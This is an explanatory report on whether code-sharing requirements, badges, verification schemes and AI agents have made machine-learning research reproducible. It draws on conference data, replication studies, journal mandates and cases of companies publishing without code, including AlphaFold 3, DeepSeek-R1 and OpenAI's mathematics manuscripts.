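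Authors whose artefacts fail the evaluation don't get the badge, and those who expect to fail can choose not to apply. Standards also vary. EuroSys, a computer-systems conference, does not accept the code-sharing site GitHub as permanent storage for the "available" badge. The pattern-recognition conference ICPR has had a reproducibility badge since 2016, but considers only accepted papers for it, so the badge doesn't affect acceptance.

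The journal IEEE Access offers one badge for code that is accessible and another for code that runs and produces the outputs the authors describe. Its staff review evidence that the authors provide. In 2026, STAI-X checks the reproducibility of figures and tables in the main text of accepted papers. It asks authors to supply enough material to reproduce as many of these as possible, and lets them say that coverage is only partial.

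Some venues require code without evaluating it. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that ASIACCS, a computer-security conference, required code in 2026 unless authors had a valid reason to withhold it, but had no process for evaluating the code that year. The database conference VLDB also requires code. Such a requirement lets readers look for mistakes after publication, but it doesn't assure them that anyone has already checked the code.

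Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, concluded that badges often show that artefacts exist but don't consistently guarantee that the code will run as described. They checked 640 papers that apply language models to programming tasks for seven kinds of problem, including missing scripts, unspecified software versions and undocumented data. They judged the code by reading each repository's files and instructions, so their conclusion concerns whether the material looked complete enough to run. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study which found that papers with the "available" badge were more likely to keep their artefacts online over the long term. The same study found that artefact evaluation generally did not make papers more visible, so authors may gain little from the extra work.

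After publication, anyone may check a paper at their own expense. The heaviest sanction at this stage is retraction. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study that found a retraction rate of 0.05% for AI and machine-learning papers. The rate may be this low because few papers deserve retraction, or because few people check papers or their findings never reach an editor.

### Checking logs and scores

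Hicsonmez and colleagues propose checking logs and scores instead of the full code, in two levels that a conference could introduce one after the other. At the first level, authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, including the curves that track a model's progress in training. Reviewers would compare these with the paper and could ask for clarification. Many researchers already record such logs automatically, so this would add little work for authors.

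At the second level, authors also submit their model's outputs and the program that scores them. One reviewer reads the program, runs it and compares the result with the paper's. The area chair summarises the findings, and the conference publishes a rating for each paper. For logs, the rating is consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. For scores, reviewers judge whether the recomputed number is similar enough, questionably different or definitely different. Reviewers would also visit each promised code repository once the conference opens, because some authors leave a "code coming soon" page up for a year or more.

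Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers on the scoring step. A short script took about 5 minutes on average, and a longer one between 45 minutes and an hour. At a conference with 10,000 submissions, one such check per paper would take volunteers roughly 830 to 10,000 hours. The team considers this acceptable because it is far less work than reviewing a full paper. But the test used only two scripts, which the team had prepared as examples. Ordinary authors would probably submit messier material, and the published times don't include reading the logs.

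The check would catch copying errors, but it would do less about the selective reporting that Henderson and colleagues described in reinforcement learning. Authors would choose which logs to submit, and reviewers couldn't tell from a log of the best run whether other runs went badly. Requiring logs of every run would help, but reviewers couldn't easily tell whether any were missing.

Authors could still claim an exemption if they gave a reason, such as that their data is private or that a competition's organisers hold the correct answers. Copyright would not be an accepted reason, because reviewers already promise confidentiality. No conference has adopted the scheme. CVPR let authors upload logs in 2026, but used them to study how much computing power was used.

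### Verification after publication

Code verification takes longer than conference reviewing allows, so López-Moreno and colleagues propose moving it to after publication. Journals and publishers of conference proceedings would keep an open invitation for any research group to choose a published paper, repeat the work and submit a report. The report would list the claims tested, compare the old and new results, and give the hardware, settings and tolerance used. The checkers would also have to attest to their independence. Referees, including the paper's original reviewers where possible, would assess only whether the evidence supports a badge.

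A paper could earn at most one badge for a successful reproduction with the authors' code and one for a successful replication with new code. This limit is meant to spread checkers across more papers. An AI agent's translation of the authors' program into another language would not count as a replication. Refereed reports of failed attempts would appear alongside the original paper after its authors had a chance to respond, and editors could then correct or retract the paper.

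Students and early-career researchers would do most of the work and receive a citable publication in return. Journals would have to find referees and maintain the records. López-Moreno and colleagues expect the extra editorial work to be slight, but the actual workload will be unknown until someone runs the pilot they suggest, in which volunteers would verify five to ten papers in six months.

Their argument for giving the job to publishers is stronger. Papers with Code, a popular website, linked papers to implementations of their methods, many contributed by people other than the authors. The site disappeared in mid-2025, and some of those links are lost for good. A record attached to the published paper should last longer, and readers would see it without searching elsewhere.

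The scheme's weak point is that it awards badges only for full verification. The NeurIPS challenge showed that attempts to reproduce a paper's results often don't end in a simple pass or fail. A student who confirmed three claims out of five would get no badge for months of work, so students have reason to choose simple, inexpensive papers that are likely to pass. The scheme would also miss some errors. López-Moreno and colleagues mention a common benchmark for machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items) that contained wrong values and affected six years of research. Anyone who reran those experiments on the same benchmark would have confirmed the published numbers.

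### Agents that rerun papers

All these proposals depend on scarce volunteers, so researchers have tried to give the work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether agents could rerun experiments with the original code and data. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested the harder task of rebuilding a study from the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Paper2Code, a system that generates code from papers, reached a replication rate of roughly 45% on PaperBench.

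In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research website AlphaXiv ran a much larger trial of the method. They invited the public to use agents to reproduce the major claims of every ICML 2026 paper. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed each agent to identify a paper's claims, test them and keep a logbook. An automated judge then assessed the published logbooks. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants.

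Abid's blog post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, it found at least one claim that an agent had falsified or contested.

These percentages don't measure how much of ICML's research is sound. An agent may fail to confirm a claim because the claim is false, because the authors released too little, or because $20 doesn't buy enough computing. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so at least some verdicts depended on who did the checking. The figures also don't include the automated judge's error rate.

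The quality of individual attempts also varied. One participant in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena, chose a paper on a method for running language models on long texts. According to the logbook, the participant tested a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten mathematics problems, with two attempts at each. This test provides almost no evidence about the paper's method. The participant presented it as a stand-in and claimed credit only for small-scale work, not a verified result, but a reader who saw only the total number of logbooks would count it as another reproduction attempt.

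López-Moreno and colleagues still prefer human checkers, arguing that agents are costly and unreliable and that a person can be held accountable for a mistake. Hicsonmez and colleagues are more hopeful about a narrower use, in which a secure model compares a paper with its code and a human reviewer investigates the discrepancies. The ICML trial supports the second approach. Agents can cover thousands of papers in under three weeks, which no committee could do, and a contested claim shows a reviewer where to look. But so many results conflict that an editor would need a person to confirm the fault before rejecting or retracting a paper.

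## Did the requirements make published results reproducible?

Requirements to share code could lead more authors to release their code and allow others to reproduce more of the published results. Code sharing is fairly easy to count, and researchers have counted it at the leading machine-learning conferences. Reproducibility takes far more work to measure, and the main attempts to repeat the field's results by hand used papers from before the 2019 policies. The best evidence on compulsory sharing therefore comes from journals in other fields.

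### Code sharing from 2021 to 2025

Hicsonmez and colleagues counted the accepted papers with public code at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV (which meets every other year). They searched about 55,000 papers for links to code and downloaded the repositories. A small language model then judged whether each repository contained training code, testing code, or trained weights. Their counts give these shares of accepted papers with training code.

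| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 37.2% | 44.9% | 43.3% | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| ICCV | 39.8% | – | 46.0% | – | 35.0% |
| ICLR | 46.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| ICML | 29.9% | 39.0% | 40.0% | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 36.8% | 36.6% | 43.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues conclude that code sharing rose for several years and then fell markedly at all five conferences in 2025, with the decline at CVPR and ICLR starting in 2023. The counts support this for training code, but less clearly if papers with only testing code also count as sharing. By that looser standard, ICML's share rose slightly in 2025, from 43.7% to 44.5%, and ICLR's stayed within a percentage point of 52% from 2022 onwards. The share fell from 46.2% to 44.1% at CVPR, from 50.9% to 49.3% at NeurIPS, and from 47.9% to 41.0% over two years at ICCV. Outside ICCV,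 the main change is that fewer authors release the code needed to retrain their models.

Differences of a point or two may be measurement error. Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted the language model's instructions until its answers matched a person's on a sample of 100 papers. That agreement is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on the other papers, because the instructions were tuned to the sample. The team believes the model slightly overcounts papers with code, but lacked the resources to calculate error bars. The search would also miss code that authors uploaded as a file without linking to it.

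NeurIPS's steep drop in 2025 looks especially doubtful. The language model identified a code link in 96% of that year's papers, up from 73% in 2023, and the team could download nothing from 41% of those links, up from 21%. The model may have mislabeled other links as code, and if so, it could have missed real repositories.

The number of papers with training code at the four annual conferences rose 16%, from 5,252 in 2024 to 6,083 in 2025. The share of papers with training code fell because the conferences accepted 31% more papers.

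Late releases probably explain part of the decline. Hicsonmez and colleagues don't say when they downloaded the code, but they consulted their citation database in January 2026. If they downloaded the code at about the same time, NeurIPS 2025 authors had only about a month after the conference to post it. The ICCV counts also fit this explanation. The share of papers with a working repository barely changed between 2023 and 2025 (55.7% and 53.9%), but the share of those repositories with neither training nor testing code rose from 14% to 24%. If it had stayed at 14%, the share of ICCV papers with code would have fallen by less than two percentage points instead of seven. Authors will presumably add code to some of these repositories later, though perhaps not all.

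Late posting is a poor explanation for the small decline in code sharing at CVPR between 2022 and 2024, because those authors had at least a year and a half to post their code. Separating late sharing from no sharing would require counting each conference's code at the same interval after the conference.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also checked whether conferences were accepting more theoretical papers, which may have no code to release, but found that the share of such papers was falling. From experience, they name three common reasons for missing code: authors had no time to tidy it, the person who wrote it left, or a company didn't want to disclose it. They didn't measure how often each reason applies, so the counts can't show whether commercial secrecy caused the decline.

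Siddiq and colleagues report modest improvements in recent years among the papers they checked on language models in software engineering. But the papers in their sample up to January 2024 came from a wide range of venues, while the later ones came from three top software engineering conferences, so some of the improvement could reflect the shift to better venues.

Conferences encouraged authors to share code throughout this period. This may have kept release rates higher than they would otherwise have been, but the proportion of papers releasing training code still fell.

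### Citations as a reason to share

In the five-conference count, papers with public code have on average more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe the link as a correlation, but hope it will persuade authors to share their code. Sharing could plausibly increase citations, since researchers who can download a method are more likely to build on it or compare their own work with it. Some of the team's colleagues refuse to compare their methods with any paper that lacks code.

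Other explanations are just as plausible. As with the review scores at NeurIPS 2019, teams with more time may both write better papers and share more code. Some topics attract more citations, and researchers who work on them share code more often. Citations may also lead to code sharing, because authors whose paper attracts attention receive requests for the code and so have more reason to post it. A few very popular projects can raise an average substantially. When repositories credit earlier code that they build on, 81.5% of the credits go to the most popular fifth of the credited repositories. Posting code therefore can't be expected to double an ordinary paper's citations.

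### Rebuilding 255 papers from their text

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest attempt by one person to reproduce published results. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. These were replications, since he wrote new programs without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as a success if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he allowed some leeway on the numbers. For example, he would accept a claim that a method was 700 times faster if he measured it as 300 times faster. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

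Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors did not (4%). This contrast probably overstates how much papers in general depend on their authors' help, because he didn't choose the 50 at random. He often wrote because something in the paper was unclear or missing, so these papers were probably harder than average to reproduce. He reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact (68%), so most papers needed no help from their authors.

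The authors who replied may also differ from those who did not. They may have described their methods more carefully in the first place, or may still have had their notes and files. Raff counted any reply, useful or not, and he suggests that getting one may have motivated him to keep trying. The 81-point gap therefore can't be read as the effect of the authors' help.

A study in economics gives a more modest estimate of how much authors' help matters. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* reports that Chang and Li tried to reproduce 67 papers from the materials deposited with journals, and succeeded with 33% on their own and 43% with the authors' help. Both figures cover the same papers, so differences between helpful and unhelpful authors can't explain the gap. But Chang and Li had the original materials, and help may matter more to someone who has only the text.

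Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful replication. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were replicated more often, which supports an item on the NeurIPS checklist. Naming the exact hardware made no clear difference. The year of publication didn't either, so there was no sign that results had become harder to replicate, though most of the papers dated from 2000 or later. He never managed to replicate a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one.

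Readability was the strongest predictor, but Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation, so a paper that is hard to implement will score badly almost by definition. Papers with many equations per page also did worse, apparently because they were harder to read.

Whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference either. Raff deliberately avoided using that code, so the result shows that authors who share code don't necessarily describe their methods better, not that code is useless. He did not expect that encouraging authors to release code would by itself make papers easier to rebuild from their text.

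His selection of papers probably raised the success rate. He dropped any paper whose code he had looked at before succeeding, which removed some papers he had failed to reproduce. Many of the remaining papers described well-known algorithms that he wanted for his own software library, and he could consult lecture notes on them. He also made every attempt himself, and someone with different training might have failed on other papers.

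### The same effort with the code to hand

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the remaining 22, using the original code where they could get it and without contacting the authors. They counted a paper as a success if every experiment they completed agreed with the original, and as a partial success if only some did.

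| What the authors shared | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team fully or partly reproduced the results of 86% of the papers with code and data and 33% of those with data alone. But the first group has only seven papers. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

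The standard of success was also lenient, since one matching experiment was enough for a partial success. The team completed every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, and when a paper came with code, they attempted only the experiments it covered. The 86% is therefore not the share of published numbers that the team confirmed. Gundersen and colleagues also mention a study of eight language-processing papers with open code and data, in which the researchers could repeat only 25%. Highly cited papers may be easier to repeat because many people have already used the methods and found the problems.

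Even so, there is good reason to think the code itself helped. Gundersen and colleagues found ambiguous descriptions of the implementation in 12 of the 22 papers, and readers of such a paper have to guess what the authors did unless they can check the code. Attempts to reproduce the two papers that shared only a compiled program, which runs but can't be read, both failed. The team had classed those two with the papers that shared only data.

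The condition of the code mattered less than the team had expected. They could work with programs that were poorly documented, incomplete or of uncertain version. Poorly documented data was a bigger obstacle. In five papers, the dataset named in the paper did not match the version online, and in four, the authors did not describe how they had divided the data for training and testing. The team could not reproduce any of these papers, even partially.

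These findings suggest that a conference could get much of the benefit by requiring authors to post whatever code they have and an exact record of the data. But the ranking of obstacles is tentative, because Gundersen and colleagues fitted a statistical model with 20 kinds of problem to 22 papers and kept none back for testing. The model classified 91% of the papers correctly, which is unsurprising for a model with nearly as many variables as papers.

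The two replication projects' results are compatible, because Gundersen and colleagues used the released code, which probably helped them a great deal, while Raff ignored it and so got little from it. Neither project tested the effect of a requirement, since every paper they tried to reproduce appeared before NeurIPS introduced its policy, and authors who shared code in 2014 did so by choice.

### Journals that made sharing compulsory

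Other fields offer evidence on requirements themselves. In February 2011, the journal Science adopted a policy requiring authors to provide data and code on request after publication. In *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) requested these materials for a random sample of 204 papers published under the policy and obtained them for 44%. They report that they could reproduce the findings of 26%, and judge the policy better than none but insufficient.

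The sample included no papers from before the policy, so it can't show how much the policy helped. It does show the weakness of a requirement that applies only when somebody asks. By then the journal has already published the paper, so it has lost its simplest way to make authors comply.

Until 2019, Management Science, a leading business journal, encouraged authors to disclose their data. For articles submitted from June 2019, it required authors to provide data and code before an article went into production. Volunteer editors checked that each package was complete and tried to run the code, but they did not compare the output with the article. Authors could withhold data that was confidential, proprietary or under licence if they described its source and how they had prepared it.

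For *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 700 volunteers to test the packages. The volunteers spent over 6,500 hours on 459 articles, 419 of them under the new policy. An article counted as "largely reproduced" if small differences remained but the conclusions did not change.

| Articles considered | Before the policy | Under the policy |
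|---|---|---|
| All, counting those without a package as failures | 6.6% | 67.5% |
| Only those with a package | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Only those with a package, accessible data and workable software | 75.9% | 95.3% |

The percentages show the share of articles that the volunteers fully or largely reproduced. The large rise in the top row is mostly because more articles came with a package, which only 42 of the 334 earlier articles had. Fišar and colleagues searched elsewhere for the materials of 50 randomly chosen earlier articles without a package and found none.

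Among articles with a package, the rise from 55% to 67.5% is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is also biased against the policy, because authors who had volunteered their materials were probably more confident in them, and none of the earlier packages came from finance, where licensed data is common. When data and software obstacles are set aside, the compulsory packages did clearly better than the voluntary ones. The editors' check may be the reason, since missing or faulty code seems to have been more common in the voluntary packages. Changes in software may also have made the older packages harder to reproduce.

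Inaccessible data prevented reproduction far more often than bad code did. Volunteers could not get some or all of the data for 29% of the articles under the policy, and lack of access contributed to 88% of the failures. Different results contributed to only 4%. A requirement with generous exceptions for data can therefore produce well-organised packages that outsiders still can't rerun.

For articles that volunteers could not verify, the journal's code editor began encouraging authors to add log files showing that the program had produced the reported results. About half of these articles came with logs for every result, and volunteers judged 60% of all the unverifiable articles consistent with their logs. This puts verifiability into practice, but it has the same weakness as the proposal for conferences because the authors supply the logs.

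The 67.5% is somewhat generous because, for the 294 articles with two reports, Fišar and colleagues used the more favourable report when the two disagreed. They reasoned that a volunteer may fail through inexperience but is unlikely to reach the published numbers by accident. The two volunteers agreed 86% of the time on whether an article was at least largely reproducible.

Much of the difference in reproducibility between journals seems to come from enforcement. Fišar and colleagues describe the case of the Journal of Money, Credit and Banking, one of the first to adopt a data policy. A 1986 study found that only eight of the first 54 articles under the policy had materials good enough to attempt a reproduction. Two decades later, researchers could reproduce only 7.5% of the relevant articles the journal had published between 1996 and 2002.

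By contrast, Brodeur (2026) reports on 110 papers published in 2022 and 2023 by 12 economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. Most of these journals have an editor who enforces the policy and checks before publication whether the results can be reproduced. The project's teams reproduced over 85% of the claims. Together, the studies show that a journal can have a written policy that almost no one follows. They can't show how much of the improvement is due to the editors, because they are decades apart and used different standards.

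### Mistakes that survive a successful rerun

Even perfect compliance would leave some false results in place. The clearest example is the data leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan documented. Code with leakage can still reproduce a paper's results, so a team that measured a policy by counting successful reruns would record the paper as a success.

Authors can also inflate their scores in ways that leave little trace in the released program. Hicsonmez and colleagues consider it bad practice to stop training when the test score peaks, to publish only the best checkpoint from several training runs, or to leave difficult examples out of the test. If researchers release the resulting checkpoint and a short script for testing it, anyone can reproduce the score. Someone who trained the model again might get a lower score and have no way to tell why. The decline in released training code therefore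 removes some of the evidence readers need to find these problems.

The code may also do something different from what the paper describes. Gundersen and colleagues warn that a successful run may not reflect a true finding unless the person repeating the study reads and understands the code. A badge or a count of working repositories can't show whether anyone has done so.

Researchers in the economics and political science project also varied the original analyses to see whether the results held up. Brodeur puts this kind of robustness at 72%, compared with more than 85% for reproducibility. Even at journals with strict sharing rules, some reproducible results therefore depend on particular choices in the analysis. Open code made it possible to discover this, but the researchers had to do additional work to test the results.

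### What the requirements themselves changed

None of these studies randomly assigned a requirement to some papers. The best-supported claim is that compulsory deposit gets materials released. At Management Science, the share of articles with a package rose from about one in eight to all of them, and the journal would not send an article to production without one. A gradual change in authors' attitudes is unlikely to explain such a large jump in so few years.

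The policy's effect on reproducibility is less certain. Fišar and colleagues say they can't establish from their data that the policy caused the improvement, because authors' attitudes and the journal's enforcement may have changed independently of it. They also had no comparison journal that kept its old rules over the same years.

A stronger design follows articles over a longer period. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) used an interrupted time series to study a compulsory open data policy at the psychology journal Cognition. Researchers measure the trend before a rule and check whether it shifts when the rule begins. This lets them distinguish the rule's effect from a steady improvement already under way, but not from the effect of another change at the same time.

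The evidence for machine learning supports a weaker conclusion. Code sharing rose at NeurIPS when the conference began asking for it in 2019, but other influences may have contributed. The studies described here do not allow a comparison of reproducibility before and after that policy. The papers Raff examined end in 2017 and those Gundersen and colleagues examined end in 2016, while the agents in the 2026 trial tested only new papers, under a different standard. Running the same agents on samples of papers from 2018 and 2020 would give a rough comparison if the older software still worked.

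A conference could learn more by randomising enforcement. It could keep the same code-sharing rule for every author but randomly choose which accepted papers have their repositories checked before publication. People who don't know which papers were checked could later try to reproduce a sample from each group. Comparing the groups would show whether checking makes results more reproducible.

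## What happened when companies published without their code?

Management Science withheld articles from publication until their authors supplied code and data. Nature could do the same. Its editorial policy, as quoted in the GGR Newsletter, requires authors to make "materials, data, code, and associated protocols promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". Because the policy rules out only "undue" qualifications, editors must decide which restrictions are acceptable. Three papers from commercial AI developers show how much freedom this gives companies.

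### Google Health's breast-cancer system

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported in Nature that their AI system could outperform radiologists at breast-cancer screening in specific settings. They withheld the training code, saying it depended heavily on Google's internal tools, infrastructure and hardware. They said their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

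Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They listed the settings another team would need to train each of the system's three neural networks. For one network, McKinney and colleagues had given only the batch size, the number of examples it processes at a time. For another, they had left out the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, and the number of passes through the data. They also hadn't given the settings for the random alterations they made to training images, which can considerably affect performance.

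The critics, who included Joelle Pineau, suggested several ways for Google to release some of its materials. It could publish code that wouldn't run elsewhere, which NeurIPS already accepted, or use a small public dataset to show how the code processed images. If the scans had to stay private, Google could publish the model's predictions with the correct labels so that others could recalculate the scores. At a minimum, they said, a few highly trained independent investigators should be able to examine the data and verify the analysis. Without such materials, they argued, the paper was "a promotion of a closed technology".

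McKinney and colleagues replied that any researcher could apply for access to the larger of their two datasets, and that another group had already published results on it. The second dataset came from an American hospital system and wasn't theirs to share. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum but still withheld the code. They said that most of their work built on components Google had already made public, and that much of the rest had little scientific value because it moved data around or coordinated Google's computers.

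They gave other reasons for withholding the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and people might misuse an unapproved version. Attackers might extract information about the patients in the training data. Developers also need to make money from medical technology to keep producing it.

The medical-device argument is a good reason not to let strangers use the model on patients, but it doesn't apply to the training code. The claim that the remaining code had little scientific value is hard to accept on trust, because researchers often introduce leakage while preparing data, as happened with the mental health classifier. McKinney and colleagues didn't respond directly to the suggestion that they publish predictions and labels, though they urged caution with anything derived from patient data. Nature published the critique and the reply together in October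 2020, more than eight months after receiving the critique.

### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures proteins form with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Google DeepMind developed it with its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, which uses the model to look for drugs. DeepMind had made the previous version open source, but it released neither the code nor the weights for AlphaFold 3. Researchers could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day.

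At least one of the paper's referees, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, repeatedly asked for the code during review but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). On 14 May, he and other researchers sent Nature a letter criticising it for publishing the paper without requiring the code.

DeepMind and Nature gave different reasons for publishing AlphaFold3 without its code. DeepMind said the website struck the right balance between research access and commercial interests, according to a Nature news report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to cite biosecurity and ethical concerns, according to ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. Biosecurity might justify restricting who can use the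 weights, and commercial interests might justify a licence that bars competitors, but neither explains very well why referees, who review papers in confidence, couldn't inspect the code.

The opinion piece also argues that Nature should hold companies to the same standard as everyone else. DeepMind could have posted the paper as a preprint (a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed) or written a blog post until it was ready to release the materials. On this view, the company was free to keep its code secret, but Nature shouldn't have lent its reputation to a result that readers couldn't reproduce.

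The website allowed some checking, because a researcher who had determined a structure in the laboratory could compare it with AlphaFold 3's prediction. But a good match might mean only that the model had seen a very similar structure in training, and outsiders would need details of the training data to rule that out.

DeepMind quickly changed course and promised an open version within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use only. At first, only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. Goddard (2024) told a mailing list in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that approval took two to three days. University laboratories could now run the model on their own computers, but drug companies still could not run it for their own research.

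Meanwhile, Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery built similar models in 2024 using the paper's description. Their work suggests the description was good enough for well-funded experts to follow. But, as with TRPO, any difference in scores would be hard to explain without the original code.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek withheld different materials. In January 2025, it posted a preprint about R1, a language model for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, and let anyone download the weights. Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that people had by then downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, and describes R1 as probably the first major large language model to go through peer review.

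In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about the kinds of training data and the model's safety. In the supplementary material, it also disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for R1's base model.

The referees also asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which couldn't be determined from the weights alone. Media reports had said that OpenAI researchers suspected it had. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the base model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but noted that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's method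 could work without OpenAI's outputs. Those attempts make DeepSeek's account plausible, but they don't show what data it used.

Only the training data could show that, and DeepSeek has not published it. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a catalogue of AI models' openness, lists the data for both stages of training as undocumented apart from its claimed size. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a critique that also faults the Nature paper for its opaque data and for being difficult to reproduce.

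Even so, outsiders could do far more with R1 than with Google's breast-cancer system. They could run it on any question, including questions about its safety, and compare its answers with the published scores. Tunstall argued that it becomes very hard to tell whether such systems pose risks without a norm of publicly sharing much of this process.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

In some fields, such as mathematics, a company can keep its method secret and still publish everything outsiders need to check a result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI didn't name the model or publish the prompts, according to International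 Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A mathematician can check a theorem without the model or the prompts. A proof is a series of steps from accepted assumptions to a conclusion, and anyone with the relevant expertise can check whether each step follows, wherever the proof came from.

Computers can do part of this work if someone translates the theorem and its proof into a formal language such as Lean. Lean then checks that every step follows from the stated assumptions and earlier results. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", which readers can search for to find gaps. Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs of ten other results that OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no such markers.

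OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for only about 42% of the main results in the October release. Within a day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

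Lean also doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one the paper claims to prove. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge could compare the two because it had both documents, and it found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen believed the Lean version did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

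On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of a famous problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. But it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until outsiders can read the proof, they must rely on the company's claim and the committee's eventual judgement.

### Why safety claims can't be checked the same way

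The October release also supported claims about the model itself, which are much harder to check. OpenAI said that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. A correct proof doesn't show how long the model took, how much help it had or how often it failed on similar problems. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve too. Without them, readers can't judge how reliable the model is.

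A claim that a model is safe is of this second kind. Suppose the developer in the earlier example publishes a complete record of its model's attempts to break into the practice networks, all of which failed. Readers can confirm those failures from the record, but not that the model would also fail with a better prompt, more computing time or a different network. The developer's conclusion that the model is safe depends on those untested cases.

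A finding that the model did break in is easier to check, because outsiders with a copy of the practice network could enter the same commands and see whether they worked. They would still have to trust the developer's claim that the model found the commands without help. Published outputs can therefore provide strong evidence of danger but only limited evidence of safety, however many harmless ones are published.

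Formal proof isn't an easy way around this. Someone would have to define in exact mathematical terms what counts as helping an attacker, then prove that the model never does it in any possible conversation. The Navier–Stokes mismatch shows that even mathematicians can end up with a formal proof that differs from the written one, and "safe" is far vaguer than anything in the equations of fluid motion. Safety evaluations instead test a sample of cases, so outsiders need to know how the developer chose and ran the tests.

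### What made companies release more

Public criticism best explains why DeepMind changed its policy. Soon after scientists objected, DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3's code. Nature had already published the paper by then, so it could no longer threaten to reject it. The journal's written policy probably helped the critics, because they could point to a rule that Nature hadn't enforced. Competition is a weaker explanation, since rival versions appeared after the promise, though they may have discouraged DeepMind from delaying the release.

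Criticism achieved less at Google Health. The company published an addendum with settings it could disclose at little disadvantage to itself, but kept the code and the model private. DeepSeek had released R1's weights months before Nature published the paper, so the journal's rules probably didn't prompt the release. DeepSeek may have hoped that an open model would attract users from its American rivals, but its exchanges with the referees don't show why it released the weights. The referees did get DeepSeek to explain more about the model.

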